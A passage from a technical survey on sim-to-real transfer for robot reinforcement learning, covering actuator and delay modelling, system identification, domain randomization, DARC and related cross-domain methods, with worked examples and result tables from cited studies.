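| Rigid model of a flexible part | Bending and vibration | Lock the motor and load the part |
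| Coarse numerical integration | Errors that build up over long tasks | Halve the simulator's time step |
| No wear or heating | Performance that drifts over time | Repeat an old recording |

A symptom only suggests where to look first, since overshoot, for example, can come from several of these faults.

Simulated motors often deliver any requested torque at once, but real motors have a maximum torque that depends on their speed, and they take time to respond. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) compares this to a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes in the command. The battery's voltage also drops under heavy load, so the motors lose torque when the robot needs it most. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained the four-legged ANYmal to run. It reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about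 3 m/s in reality, because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes.

Many simulators hide delay. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, simulated time doesn't advance while the policy computes its action, but a real robot keeps moving and receives a command based on an old measurement. Suppose a policy removes 80% of the error it observes at each step. Without delay, an error of 10 cm shrinks to 2 cm and then 0.4 cm. If the observations are one step old, the error goes from 10 to 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8 and 3.3, and the swings die out slowly. If they are two steps old, the swings grow. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) warns of such growing oscillations in a flying robot, and models separate delays for the robot's actuators, joint sensors and speed estimates.

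Contact is hard to simulate because real materials deform and their friction changes with sliding speed. Simulators often model contact at single points with a simple friction rule. A peg that slides into a simulated hole may therefore jam in a real one if it tilts slightly and the friction is higher than in the simulation.

Numerical integration error is the easiest fault to check, because the check requires no robot. The simplest integration method, Euler's, adds energy to a swinging object at every time step. An undamped spring's swings should stay the same size, but if the spring oscillates at 10 radians per second, a time step of 10 ms makes them 64% larger after one second, and a step of 5 ms makes them 28% larger. If halving the time step changes the result this much, the step is too long.

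Component checks cannot replace a test of the whole system. *Tune to Learn* (2026) examined the gains of the low-level controller, which determine how strongly the motors correct position errors. The gains that made the simulator most accurate could make transfer worse, because the controller responded strongly to commands that were only the policy's reactions to noise. Sending commands less often reduced the resulting oscillation, since the joints had time to settle between commands.

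### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

A simulator has a wrong parameter if some other setting of its existing parameters would reproduce the target, and a missing mechanism if no setting would. Fitting the parameters to data (system identification) can correct a wrong parameter but not a missing mechanism. Aljalbout and colleagues make the same point about simulators that treat flexible objects as rigid.

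A missing mechanism often shows up as best-fitting parameters that change with the conditions. Suppose air drag on a vehicle grows with the square of its speed, but the simulator has only constant friction. Friction fitted at 2 m/s will match the recording at that speed. At 4 m/s the real resistance is four times as large, so the fitted value is far too low.

Hong and colleagues studied a mechanism in their robot's legs that was missing from the simulation. In each leg, a linkage of bars connects the motors to the joints. The linkage forms closed loops, which are awkward to simulate, so engineers often replace it with a simple chain of hip and knee and convert positions and torques between the two. This conversion leaves out part of the inertia, especially the coupling through which accelerating one joint affects the other. In a typical walking posture, the coupling in the simple chain was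 a tenth of the value Hong and colleagues derived from measurements of the real leg.

They trained policies in four versions of the simulator and had the robot walk in a circle. The gap in the table is the average difference between simulated and real movement, as a percentage of the commanded forward speed and turning rate.

| Simulator | Gap | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chain | 17.3% | 0.167 m/s |
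| Simple chain, with heavy randomization of the legs' properties | 21.5% | 0.220 m/s |
| Motor inertia and damping corrected | 15.7% | 0.164 m/s |
| Linkage inertia also corrected | 9.9% | 0.074 m/s |

The heavy randomization varied the legs' inertia by up to 50% and their mass by up to 30%. It did not help, presumably because varying the parts of a simple chain does not recreate the missing coupling. The gap measures how well simulation and reality agree, so we can't conclude from these figures that the policy trained with heavy randomization walked worse. Each average also comes from only five laps, which give little indication of how much the result would vary with retraining.

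### Experiments that change one component

In legged robots, researchers suspected early on that simulators modeled motors poorly. In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues improved their simulator's motor model and added simulated delay, and policies trained in it made Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, trot and gallop. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a neural network on torque measurements from ANYmal's joints and used it in the simulator in place of an idealized motor model. Policies trained in that simulator could walk and recover from falls on the real robot without further training.

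Bjelonic and colleagues later compared three versions of ANYmal's simulator, using the same rewards and no randomization of the dynamics. One had no motor model, one had a newer version of Hwangbo's network, and one had a physical model fitted to about 20 seconds of leg movement in the air. On the real robot, the policy trained without a motor model failed within about three seconds of walking forward. It could still turn on the spot, so a single easy test could have missed the fault. The other two policies walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. Because the physical model includes inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one overall delay, the experiment shows that the joint dynamics mattered but not which part of them.

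Zaim, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties*, isolated a smaller component, how fast the steering can accelerate. Their robot weighs about 100 kg, steers with all four wheels and has to park at a given position and angle. They trained a policy in the simulator PyBullet, where the wheels respond almost instantly, and tested it in Gazebo, which runs the manufacturer's motor controllers. They then limited the steering acceleration in PyBullet and trained a new policy.

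| Training simulator | Permitted position error | Success in PyBullet | Success in Gazebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration limits | 15 cm | 100% | 45% |
| No acceleration limits | 10 cm | 98% | 25% |
| Steering acceleration limits | 15 cm | 96% | 92% |
| Steering acceleration limits | 10 cm | 78% | 69% |

The correction lowered scores in training but greatly raised them in the target environment, so choosing the simulator with the higher training scores would have meant keeping the faulty one. The table covers a single random seed, and Gazebo is itself a simulator. However, Zaim and colleagues report that their policies also transferred to the real robot without further tuning.

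*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) used a small walking robot, miniPi, to compare the simulator's default motor settings with a motor model fitted to recorded movements. With the fitted model, the robot walked an average of 1.64 m instead of 1.12 m, and its average unwanted rotation fell from 109° to 27°.

*KlaskTron* (2026), which describes a robotic platform for competitive play, also compares correcting a mechanism with randomization. Policies trained with a learned motor model transferred without any domain randomization, while policies trained with randomization around an idealized motor failed. The model learned from 12.5 minutes of recordings. Its input covers the last ten time steps, or 0.2 seconds, so it learns the system's delay together with the motor's response. Combining the two makes the model useful for training but less useful for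 diagnosis. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) criticizes actuator networks for this tendency to combine several physical effects in one black box, and instead uses a simple physical model of the motor's torque limit at each speed.

### A robot arm with artificial muscles

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied PAMY2, a robot arm whose actuators are much harder to model than electric motors. Air-filled artificial muscles pull on tendons to move its four joints. A muscle's force depends on its past movements as well as its current state, and the friction of the tendons changes with the arm's position.

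An ordinary physics simulator models the rigid parts of the arm, and a neural network models the muscles and tendons. The network receives recent commands and joint positions and predicts the torque at each joint. The arm has no torque sensors, so the simulator converts the predicted torques into the next joint positions, and training reduces the difference between these and the recorded positions. The training data came from 2,500 random two-second movements, about 1.4 hours in total.

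To test this component, Schneider and colleagues replayed the commands from 800 new recordings and compared their network with a conventional physical model of the muscles, which had 37 parameters fitted to the same training data. The physical model was much less accurate, which suggests that it lacked some mechanism and that better parameter values alone would not have fixed this. They also trained a version of the network to match torques calculated from the recorded movements. The main method's position errors were 6% lower than this version's after one step of 2 ms and 32% lower after one second. The same torque error can cause a large or a small position error, depending on which joints it affects and in which direction, and only the main method takes this into account during training.

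They then trained policies for three tasks in simulation and ran each policy 100 times on the real arm. In the simplest task, moving to given joint angles, the version trained on torques was the most precise, with an average error of 1.01°, even though its simulator was less accurate. The two versions did about equally well at swinging a ball on a string into a cup and differed clearly only in table tennis, where a small error in the racket's position can send the ball off the table.

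| Table tennis, 100 attempts | Success | Too long | Too short | Missed ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 96 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Network trained on torques | 75 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| One network instead of five | 83 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| No penalty when the five networks disagree | 82 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Weaker penalty on abrupt commands | 54 | 16 | 8 | 22 |

The first and last rows have the same actuator model. With a weaker penalty, the policy made jerkier movements, and the model was less accurate on these because they were jerkier than those in the training data. The size of an actuator fault therefore depends on the policy, as the measured dynamics gap does.

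In the ball-in-a-cup task, Schneider and colleagues traced two common failures to different parts of the simulator. Sometimes the string wrapped around the robot's arm. The simulated string passes through the robot, so the policy had never learned to unwind it. The simulator is missing a mechanism, and no value for the string's length or stiffness would correct that. At other times, the ball bounced out of the cup after an attempted catch. They suggest tuning the simulated contact between ball and cup, which would treat the cause as a wrong parameter.

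They conclude that both failures come from the dynamics of the ball and string and are independent of the actuator model. This is convincing for the string, because the simulator cannot produce that failure. The evidence for the bouncing ball is weaker. The cup partly hides the ball from the tracking cameras, so perception may contribute. The ball also weighs 54 g, about half as much as the 107 g end of the arm, and the actuator network was trained only on movements without the ball. Correcting the contact properties, retraining and counting the bounces again would show how much of the problem comes from errors in those properties.

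Wear also changes the arm's dynamics. Its tendons stretch and its 3D-printed parts slowly deform, so after long use Schneider and colleagues have to record new data and retrain the network. They made the 800 test recordings after the policy trials, by which time the arm may already have changed, so the replay errors may be larger than they would have been right after training.

### When different parameters produce the same motion

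A simulator that reproduces a recording can still have the wrong parameters. Suppose a cart accelerates at 2 m/s² under full power. It could have a mass of 10 kg and a motor force of 20 N, or a mass of 5 kg and a force of 10 N. More recordings of acceleration on the same floor reveal only the ratio of force to mass. Driving uphill doesn't help either, since gravity slows both carts equally. But with a 5 kg load, the first cart accelerates at 1.33 m/s² and the second at 1 m/s². A policy trained with the wrong pair of values could therefore work on the empty cart and fail when the cart carries a load.

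Robots have the same problem. Bjelonic and colleagues show that multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and its controller's gains by the same number leaves its motion unchanged, so they take the gains as known and fit only the rest. To check the fitted inertia, they attached known weights to a single motor, and the results agreed with calculation to within 2% to 15%. On a complete robot, however, the fitted inertia of one joint reproduced the motion well but was about four times what the motor alone would explain. They attribute the excess mainly to leg parts that were heavier than in the design files and to the motor's control software.

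Varying the speed of the motion can separate some effects, such as those of damping, inertia and delay. Hong and colleagues drove a motor with torques that oscillated between 0.1 and 100 times a second. Damping mainly determined how much the motor's speed varied during slow oscillations, and inertia mainly determined it during fast ones. Delay shifted the response in time. A 3 ms delay is about 1° of a cycle at one oscillation per second and 54° at 50 per second. But if the assumed torque is 10% too high, the fitted inertia and damping will also be 10% too high, and the model will match the data equally well.

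Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, derive how an error in one parameter hides an error in another. In their example, a command u pushes an object and damping slows it down:

change in position = θ × u − φ × speed + noise

Here θ is the strength of the response to the command and φ is the damping. If the estimate of φ is wrong, fitting θ to the data gives an average error of

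error in θ = error in φ × Σ(u × speed) / Σu²

Suppose the speed is always half of u. If the estimated damping is too high by 0.2, the fitted θ is too high by 0.1, and the two errors cancel exactly. When the object coasts with u at zero, the error in θ has no effect and only the damping error remains.

They tested this by fitting both parameters to each of two simulated recordings, one with a steady push and one with a push that alternated between strong and weak. Both fits matched their recordings almost as closely as the noise allowed, so the match did not reveal that the parameters from the steady push were badly wrong. Those parameters predicted a new movement poorly, while the ones from the alternating push were accurate and predicted it well.

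In a larger test, Shin and colleagues fitted 50 parameters of a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They used another simulation as the target so that they would know the true values. They then trained a policy with each set of fitted values.

| Movements used for fitting | Average parameter error | Falls in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to separate the parameters | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Designed to reduce total uncertainty | 10.3% | 1.8% |
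| Ordinary walking | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| None (default parameters) | – | 22.4% |

Fitting the parameters to ordinary walking was enough to get most of the improvement. But a bad fit can be worse than none. Two other ways of choosing the movements led to average errors of 13.5% and 36.7%, and training with the resulting parameters produced no stable policy.

On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, fitting the simulator to movements designed to separate the parameters reduced its prediction error on new recordings by 14.4% from the default simulator's, compared with 11.9% for ordinary movements. The robot's control improved little. Shin and colleagues suspect that its onboard sensors provide information about too few of the parameters. They fitted the motor and joint parameters but left out the body's mass distribution, which would require external motion tracking to measure.

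## Choosing what to do about a measured gap

Sometimes it is best to leave a measured gap alone. If the source overrates every candidate policy but still ranks the best one first, changing the training won't help, and the engineer only has to correct the forecast of its performance. If the gap leads training to the wrong policy, the possible responses depend on what the engineer has, such as a source with adjustable parameters, a plausible range for the unknown parameters, some data from the target, or permission to keep learning there.

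The walker can take either the ledge or a safe path worth 0.8. In the source environment, the chance of falling from the ledge is 0.01 per step, but the safe path is the better route if that chance is above about 0.022.

### If the source is adjustable: system identification

System identification fits the source environment's parameters to data from the target. It assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the target and that the data can distinguish this setting from the others. When both assumptions hold, it removes the mismatch, and training can continue as before. Shin and colleagues' simulated robot, for example, fell far less often after such a fit.

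For the walker, the fit only has to show whether the true chance of falling is above or below 0.022. Suppose an engineer estimates it from the share of 100 steps on the real ledge that end in a fall. If the true chance is 0.05, there is a 12% probability of two falls or fewer, in which case the ledge still looks better in the fitted source. With 300 steps this probability drops below 1%, but collecting that data would cause 15 falls on average.

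Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, object that system identification requires detailed knowledge of the physics and a lot of target data. The objection about physics is fair, because someone has to decide which parameters the source should have. The amount of data needed depends on the system, since ANYmal's joints needed far less than the arm with artificial muscles.

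Fitting parameters cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks, as with the leg linkage in the previous section. Signs of a missing mechanism include best-fitting values that change with the conditions and an error that stays well above the sensor noise at every parameter setting. The engineer then has to add the mechanism or train a network to imitate it. A simulator can fit the recording well and still lack a mechanism, so the final check should use a different kind of movement.

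### If there is a plausible range: domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy across many versions of the source, with parameters drawn from a chosen range. It needs no target data, but it assumes the range includes something close to the target and that one policy can do well enough across the whole range.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the chance of falling is somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and draws it uniformly from that range for each training run. The average return on the ledge is then

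(1 − 0.9¹¹) / (11 × 0.1) = 0.62

This is less than 0.8, so training picks the safe path.

| Chance of falling in training | Average return on the ledge | Route selected | Loss if the true chance is 0.01 | Loss if the true chance is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0.90 | Ledge | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 0.04 | 0.82 | Ledge | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.62 | Safe path | 0.10 | 0 |

Randomizing over the wide range therefore gains 0.20 if the ledge is dangerous and loses 0.10 if it is not. The narrow range gives no protection, although it includes many values for which the ledge is the wrong choice. Eysenbach and colleagues criticize domain randomization for this sensitivity to the engineer's choice of parameters and ranges.

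### Why memory matters

A policy with memory can do better than a compromise, because it can identify which version of the environment it is in during the run. For example, suppose a cart has to drive ten metres to the right, but its controls are reversed in half of the training versions. A policy that receives only the cart's position cannot distinguish the two versions. If it always presses "right", it succeeds in one version and drives away from the goal in the other. A policy that stores its last command and the resulting movement can identify the version after one press.

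Chen and Hu turn this idea into a guarantee. They model the simulator as a set of M environments, one of which is the target, and assume that training finds the best possible policy with memory for a randomly chosen member of the set. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it acts well. For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the transfer loss is then at most of the order of

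D × √( M³ × H × log(MH) )

The worst possible loss is H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. If every two environments differ clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows only with a power of log H, because the agent can identify the target and then behave optimally. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of √(DMH).

For the proof, suppose some policy with memory, perhaps one that explores first and then exploits what it learned, loses at most C in every environment in the set. The policy from domain randomization has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses in the M environments add up to at most MC. None of these losses can be negative, so its loss in the target is at most MC. It remains to construct a policy for which C is small.

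The guarantee is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. Even ignoring the constants and the logarithm, the bound is below H only if H is greater than D²M³. With ten environments and a D of 10, runs must be longer than 100,000 steps. For a continuous range of parameters, Chen and Hu also require that training has a reasonable chance of drawing an environment close to the target, and that the policy's value changes smoothly around the target.

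A fall from the ledge breaks the assumption about reaching every state, because the walker can't climb back. Chen and Hu show that without that assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Memory helps little if the clearest evidence of danger is the fall. Knowing the chance of falling in advance would also help little, because choosing the better route every time would give an average return of 0.82 over the range from 0 to 0.1, compared with 0.80 for always taking the safe path.

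### Early evidence from a robot

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested randomization and memory on a Fetch robot arm that pushes a puck to a target position. They randomized 95 parameters, some very widely; the damping of each joint, for example, ranged from a fifth to 20 times its default value. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently under the same commands.

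| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Randomized training, sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Randomized training, no memory | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0 of 10 |

Randomization clearly helped, even with so few trials. The benefit of memory on the robot is less certain, since chance could plausibly explain the difference between 25 of 28 and 8 of 12. However, the policy with memory also did better in simulation and learned faster there. The real episodes were twice as long as the simulated ones, so the difference between the two columns does not measure a performance gap.

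Peng and colleagues also trained policies with memory while leaving out one kind of randomization at a time. Success on the robot fell to 5 of 17 when the time between actions was fixed, to 3 of 12 without sensor noise, to 13 of 27 with fixed puck friction and to 14 of 22 with fixed link masses. Timing and sensor noise mattered more than friction and mass, though sensor noise is a difference in observations, not in dynamics. The policy still succeeded about 91% of the time with a packet of chips attached to the bottom of the puck, a change it had never trained on.

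If the randomization range is too wide, the policy becomes too conservative and scores well below a specialist in every version of the source. If randomization omits something important, such as the leg linkage missing from Hong and colleagues' simulator, the policy does well in every version of the source but fails in the target. A common precaution is to fit the parameters first and then randomize around the fitted values, which keeps the range narrow.

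### Setting the range with recorded data

Testing each new range on the real robot could be dangerous. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, use recordings from the target instead:

1. Collect data from the original simulator and from a slightly randomized version.
2. Train a policy and several critics, which estimate its return. The critics learn to be accurate on the original data and inaccurate on the randomized data, so that they tend to disagree in unfamiliar conditions.
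3. Measure how much the critics disagree about the recordings from the target.
4. If they disagree by more than a chosen threshold, move the randomized data into the ordinary training set, widen the range and train again. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping and reconsidering the randomization or the recordings. The simulator may lack a mechanism, and widening the randomization range cannot add it.

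Low disagreement is weaker evidence because it covers only the states in the recordings, and the new policy may reach others. The critics could also all be wrong in the same direction, like the predictors in Singh's audit, because the training pushes each critic away from its own learning target but not away from the other critics.

### If there is some target data: penalizing unlikely transitions

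With some target data, the engineer can leave the source unchanged and discourage the policy from exploiting its errors. Eysenbach and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DARC, short for "domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers". It trains the policy on source transitions with the modified reward

r(s,a) + log P_target(s'|s,a) − log P_source(s'|s,a)

Together, the two added terms form the log ratio that the two classifiers described earlier estimate. They cancel if a transition is equally likely in both environments and penalize it if it is less likely in the target. The formula comes from treating training as an attempt to match the distribution of the policy's runs in the source to a desired distribution. In the desired distribution, a run's probability is proportional to its probability under the target's dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. Maximizing the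 modified reward, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, makes the two distributions match as closely as possible.

During training, the policy takes ten steps in the source for every step in the target, and the target data is used only to train the classifiers. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the method with an archer who practises outdoors in a crosswind and competes indoors. The ordinary reward teaches the archer to aim slightly to the left, while the modified reward teaches the archer to aim straight, even though all the practice takes place in the wind.

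On the ledge, surviving a step is slightly less likely in the target than in the source (0.95 instead of 0.99), so each safe step gets a penalty of 0.04. A fall is five times as likely in the target, so it gets a bonus of 1.6. Together, they lower the ledge's average return in the source by 0.24, from 0.90 to 0.67. The safe path has the same dynamics in both environments, so its return stays at 0.8 and training now picks it.

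This success depends on the scale of the rewards. If arriving by the ledge earned 10 points and arriving by the safe path earned 8, the problem would be the same, but the penalty would still be only 0.24. The ledge would score 8.8 in the source, and training would again produce a policy that takes it. An engineer who uses such a penalty therefore has to tune its weight relative to the reward.

### The guarantee and its two assumptions

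Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes the modified reward is close to the best policy for the target, provided two assumptions hold:

- Any transition that is possible in the target is also possible in the source.
- The best policy for the target earns nearly the same return in the source. If the two returns differ by at most x, the transfer loss is at most 2x.

These returns include the bonus for random actions. The guarantee does not require the best source policy to do well in the target, so it still holds when that policy exploits the simulator's flaws, which is the usual problem.

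The second assumption fails when the source is too harsh. Suppose the chance of falling is 0.05 in the source and 0.01 in the target. The ledge is now the best route in the target, with a return of 0.90, but in the source it earns only 0.60. The modified reward cannot correct this, because the log ratio averaged over source transitions is minus a KL divergence, and so is never positive. The correction can therefore lower the ledge's return but never raise it. Training produces a policy that takes the safe path, which earns 0.10 less than the ledge in the target.

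Le Pham Van and colleagues call a failure of the first assumption "deficient support" and try to fill in the missing transitions. Their method samples source transitions more often if they look likely in the target, then blends them with target transitions by taking weighted averages of the states, actions and rewards. They report clear improvements over earlier methods. However, averaging a transition with the foot on the ground and one with the foot in the air may produce a transition that is impossible in both environments, so blended data should be used carefully where contact matters.

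### Results of the reward penalty

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated tasks. In three, the robot (an arm, a HalfCheetah or an Ant) had a joint that worked in the source but was broken in the target. In the fourth, a HalfCheetah could earn reward by running forwards or backwards, but an obstacle in the target blocked it from running far backwards.

On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly in the target, with a fifth to a tenth as much target data. DARC still did well on the obstacle task, which violated the first assumption because the robot could bounce off the obstacle only in the target. Missing transitions probably do little harm when the best policy avoids them.

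Simpler methods were also competitive on the easier tasks. Training in the source and then fine-tuning in the target did as well as DARC for the broken arm and the broken HalfCheetah. Training only in the target, with ten times as many updates per step, also did as well for the arm. The evidence for choosing DARC comes more from the harder tasks, such as the Ant.

In another test, a humanoid received no reward other than the penalty. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended when the robot fell. The robot could therefore continue after a fall only in the source, and with the penalty it learned to stay standing for almost the entire episode.

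DARC worked best when the source environment allowed many ways to complete a task and the target ruled out only some of them. It typically fails by producing a policy that avoids something it needs to do. A large penalty on every route to the goal is a warning sign of this failure.

### Filtering source data by value

DARC fails in this way in the grid world of Xu and colleagues, described earlier. As the agent leaves the room in the source, it moves to a cell that the same action would almost never lead to in the target. The logarithm in the modified reward turns this low probability into a very large penalty, so the agent stays inside. Value-guided data filtering avoids this failure because it compares the values of the next cells in the source and target, which are similar.

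The method works as follows for tasks with continuous states:

1. Train several models of the target's dynamics on the available target data.
2. For each source transition, have these models predict where the same action would have led in the target.
3. Estimate the value of each predicted state, and of the state that the source actually produced.
4. Keep the 25% of source transitions whose values agree best with the predictions, and train on them together with the target data.

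Filtering source transitions by value assumes that some of them lead to states about as valuable as the target's, and that the learner can estimate those values well enough to find them. The filter can also wrongly discard rare events when the dynamics are identical. For example, a fall from a ledge has a much lower value than the outcomes the models usually predict, so the filter may discard it as a mismatch, making the ledge look safer than it is.

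Xu and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated targets with restricted joints or resized limbs, allowing 100,000 steps in each. Policies taken directly from the source barely worked. On four of the eight targets, value-guided filtering matched or beat a policy trained for a million steps in the target. DARC was competitive on only two. Ordinary fine-tuning beat value-guided filtering on two.

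They also tried using all the source data unfiltered, which worked exceptionally well when only the joints' range changed but failed when the limbs changed size. Filtering helps only when the mismatch is large enough that the discarded data would do more harm than good. An engineer can check this by training once on the pooled data, which ODRL also found to be a strong baseline.

### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 change

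Penalties and filters reduce the influence of mismatched source data. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting it instead. Suppose a motor command of 0.5 straightened a robot's leg in the source, but the same movement takes 0.8 in the target because gravity is stronger. The method keeps the recorded states before and after the movement, replaces the command with 0.8 and adjusts the reward to match. It needs only 5,000 target transitions to learn which replacement commands to use.

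This assumes that some action in the target could produce the same movement, which may not be true if a joint is broken. Correcting every transition made performance much worse on some tasks, so a second model, which predicts the target's next state, is used to check each correction. The method accepts a correction if its prediction error is less than λ times that of the original transition. The experiments use a λ of 1 or 5. With a λ of 5, a correction can pass even if its error is several times the original's.

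The theory guarantees only that the dynamics gap remaining after correction is at most the original gap plus the correcting model's error. This does not prove that correction reduces the gap, so the evidence for the method is its test scores.

Kong and colleagues use a generative model, which can produce many possible next states rather than one. It consists of the two networks described earlier, with the second adjusting the first's output to fit the target. Starting from the source helps when target data is scarce, because the second network has to learn only the difference. On held-out target data, the combined model predicted the next state more accurately than a model trained on the target alone. The method then trains on source transitions with a small estimated gap. It also deliberately explores places where the gap seems large, and removing this exploration gave the worst or second-worst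 results in all five experiments that varied it.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, consider a target that keeps changing after training, as when a robot wears out. They trained a one-legged Hopper with an existing filtering method, then restricted its joints. Its performance fell by 41% under a medium restriction and 72% under a hard one. The drops were larger when the method was given only a tenth of the target data.

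One method treats source data pessimistically. For each source transition, several models of the target predict the next state, and the learner uses the lowest-value prediction, with an adjustable weight. Target data doesn't need this caution, so the learner uses it unchanged.

| Method | Tasks | Simple baseline | Best older specialized method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting transitions (Yan and colleagues) | 24 | 28.2 | 34.1 | 43.6 |
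| Pessimism about source data (Qiao and colleagues) | 16 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| Generative model (Kong and colleagues) | 15 | 1,695 | 1,710 | 2,036 |

The first two rows show average normalized scores, with Implicit Q-Learning on the pooled data as the baseline. The third row shows average raw returns after 40,000 target steps. Its baseline is a standard algorithm that uses both datasets and partly imitates the source data. Scores can't be compared across rows because the targets and data differ.

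In all three comparisons, the new method beats the simple baseline on average by much more than the best older method does. Yan and colleagues report the best score on 18 of 24 tasks, but the baseline beats their method on three. With 100,000 target transitions instead of 5,000, the baseline also wins on a Walker2d with altered limbs, by 75.6 to 67.4. Repairing source data is most useful when target data is scarce. HalfCheetah, which earns the largest raw returns, accounts for about 70% of the improvement in Kong and colleagues' average.

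Qiao and colleagues also changed the target after training. Their results show that robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to another. In the example they discuss in detail, slightly restricting HalfCheetah's joints lowered their policy's score by 19%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the scores of two older methods fell by more than half. Slightly changing HalfCheetah's body lowered their policy's score by 42%, probably because the source data contained altered joints but no altered bodies.

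Each group of researchers tested its own method, and all the results come from simulators. The best values for several settings also varied by task, and finding them on real equipment would take more trials. These methods are worth trying when pooled training falls short, but an engineer should keep the pooled policy for comparison.

### If learning can continue in the target: fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train the source policy in the target. It assumes the least about the gap, because it needs neither the right parameters nor a source that covers every transition. But the starting policy has to be good enough to produce useful experience, the target has to provide a reward signal, and mistakes made there have to be tolerable.

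The amount of data needed can be modest. Xu and colleagues allowed 100,000 target steps, which is about 33 minutes of movement at 50 steps per second, not counting resets. A real robot arm used by As and colleagues needed only about ten minutes, with slower policy updates to prevent the downward spiral.

Fine-tuning also compares well with more elaborate methods. It matched DARC on two of four tasks and beat value-guided filtering on two of eight. Those methods also collect new experience in the target, so they don't avoid the risk. If an untested policy can't be allowed to act there, the engineer must choose between methods that use only recordings, such as those of Yan and Qiao and their colleagues, and methods that need no target data.

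Fine-tuning is unsafe when a single mistake does lasting damage. A walker learning by trial and error on a ledge with a 0.05 chance of falling per step will fall on 40% of crossings, and will need several crossings to notice that the safe path is better. Danesh and colleagues warn that even testing a randomized policy on hardware can produce unexpected and dangerous behaviour. If an older policy already operates safely in the target environment, the engineer can first use Tangri and Calliess's method to check the new one.

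Fine-tuning suits tasks that a robot can try again after failing, such as parking in a spot it overshot or picking up a soft cube it dropped. The clearest sign of trouble during fine-tuning is a value estimate that rises while the actual return falls. The engineer should then freeze the policy, collect more target data with it, and update the value estimates until they track the actual return before training the policy further.

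### From symptom to response

| Measured symptom | First response to try | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high, but the source ranks the policies correctly | Keep the policy and correct the forecast | The ranking changes for new policies |
| One parameter setting reproduces recordings at all speeds and loads | System identification | Large errors on a new kind of movement |
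| The best-fitting parameters change with speed or load | Add the missing mechanism or a learned model of it | Errors remain after the addition |
| Several settings fit equally well, or the target varies | Domain randomization, with memory if mistakes are reversible | A timid policy, or success in every variant but not in the target |
| The policy relies on transitions that are rare in the target, and other routes exist | DARC's reward penalty | A large penalty on every route to the goal |
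| Next states differ but have similar values | Value-guided filtering | No improvement over pooled data |
| Only a few target recordings exist, and live trials are impossible | Pooled training, then correction or pessimism about source data | No improvement over pooled data, or failure outside the recorded states |
| The policy nearly works, and mistakes are cheap and reversible | Fine-tuning with slow policy updates | Value estimates rise while returns fall |
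| A mistake could do lasting damage | A cautious policy, approved using recorded runs from a safe one | The new policy differs too much from the old one for the recordings to apply |
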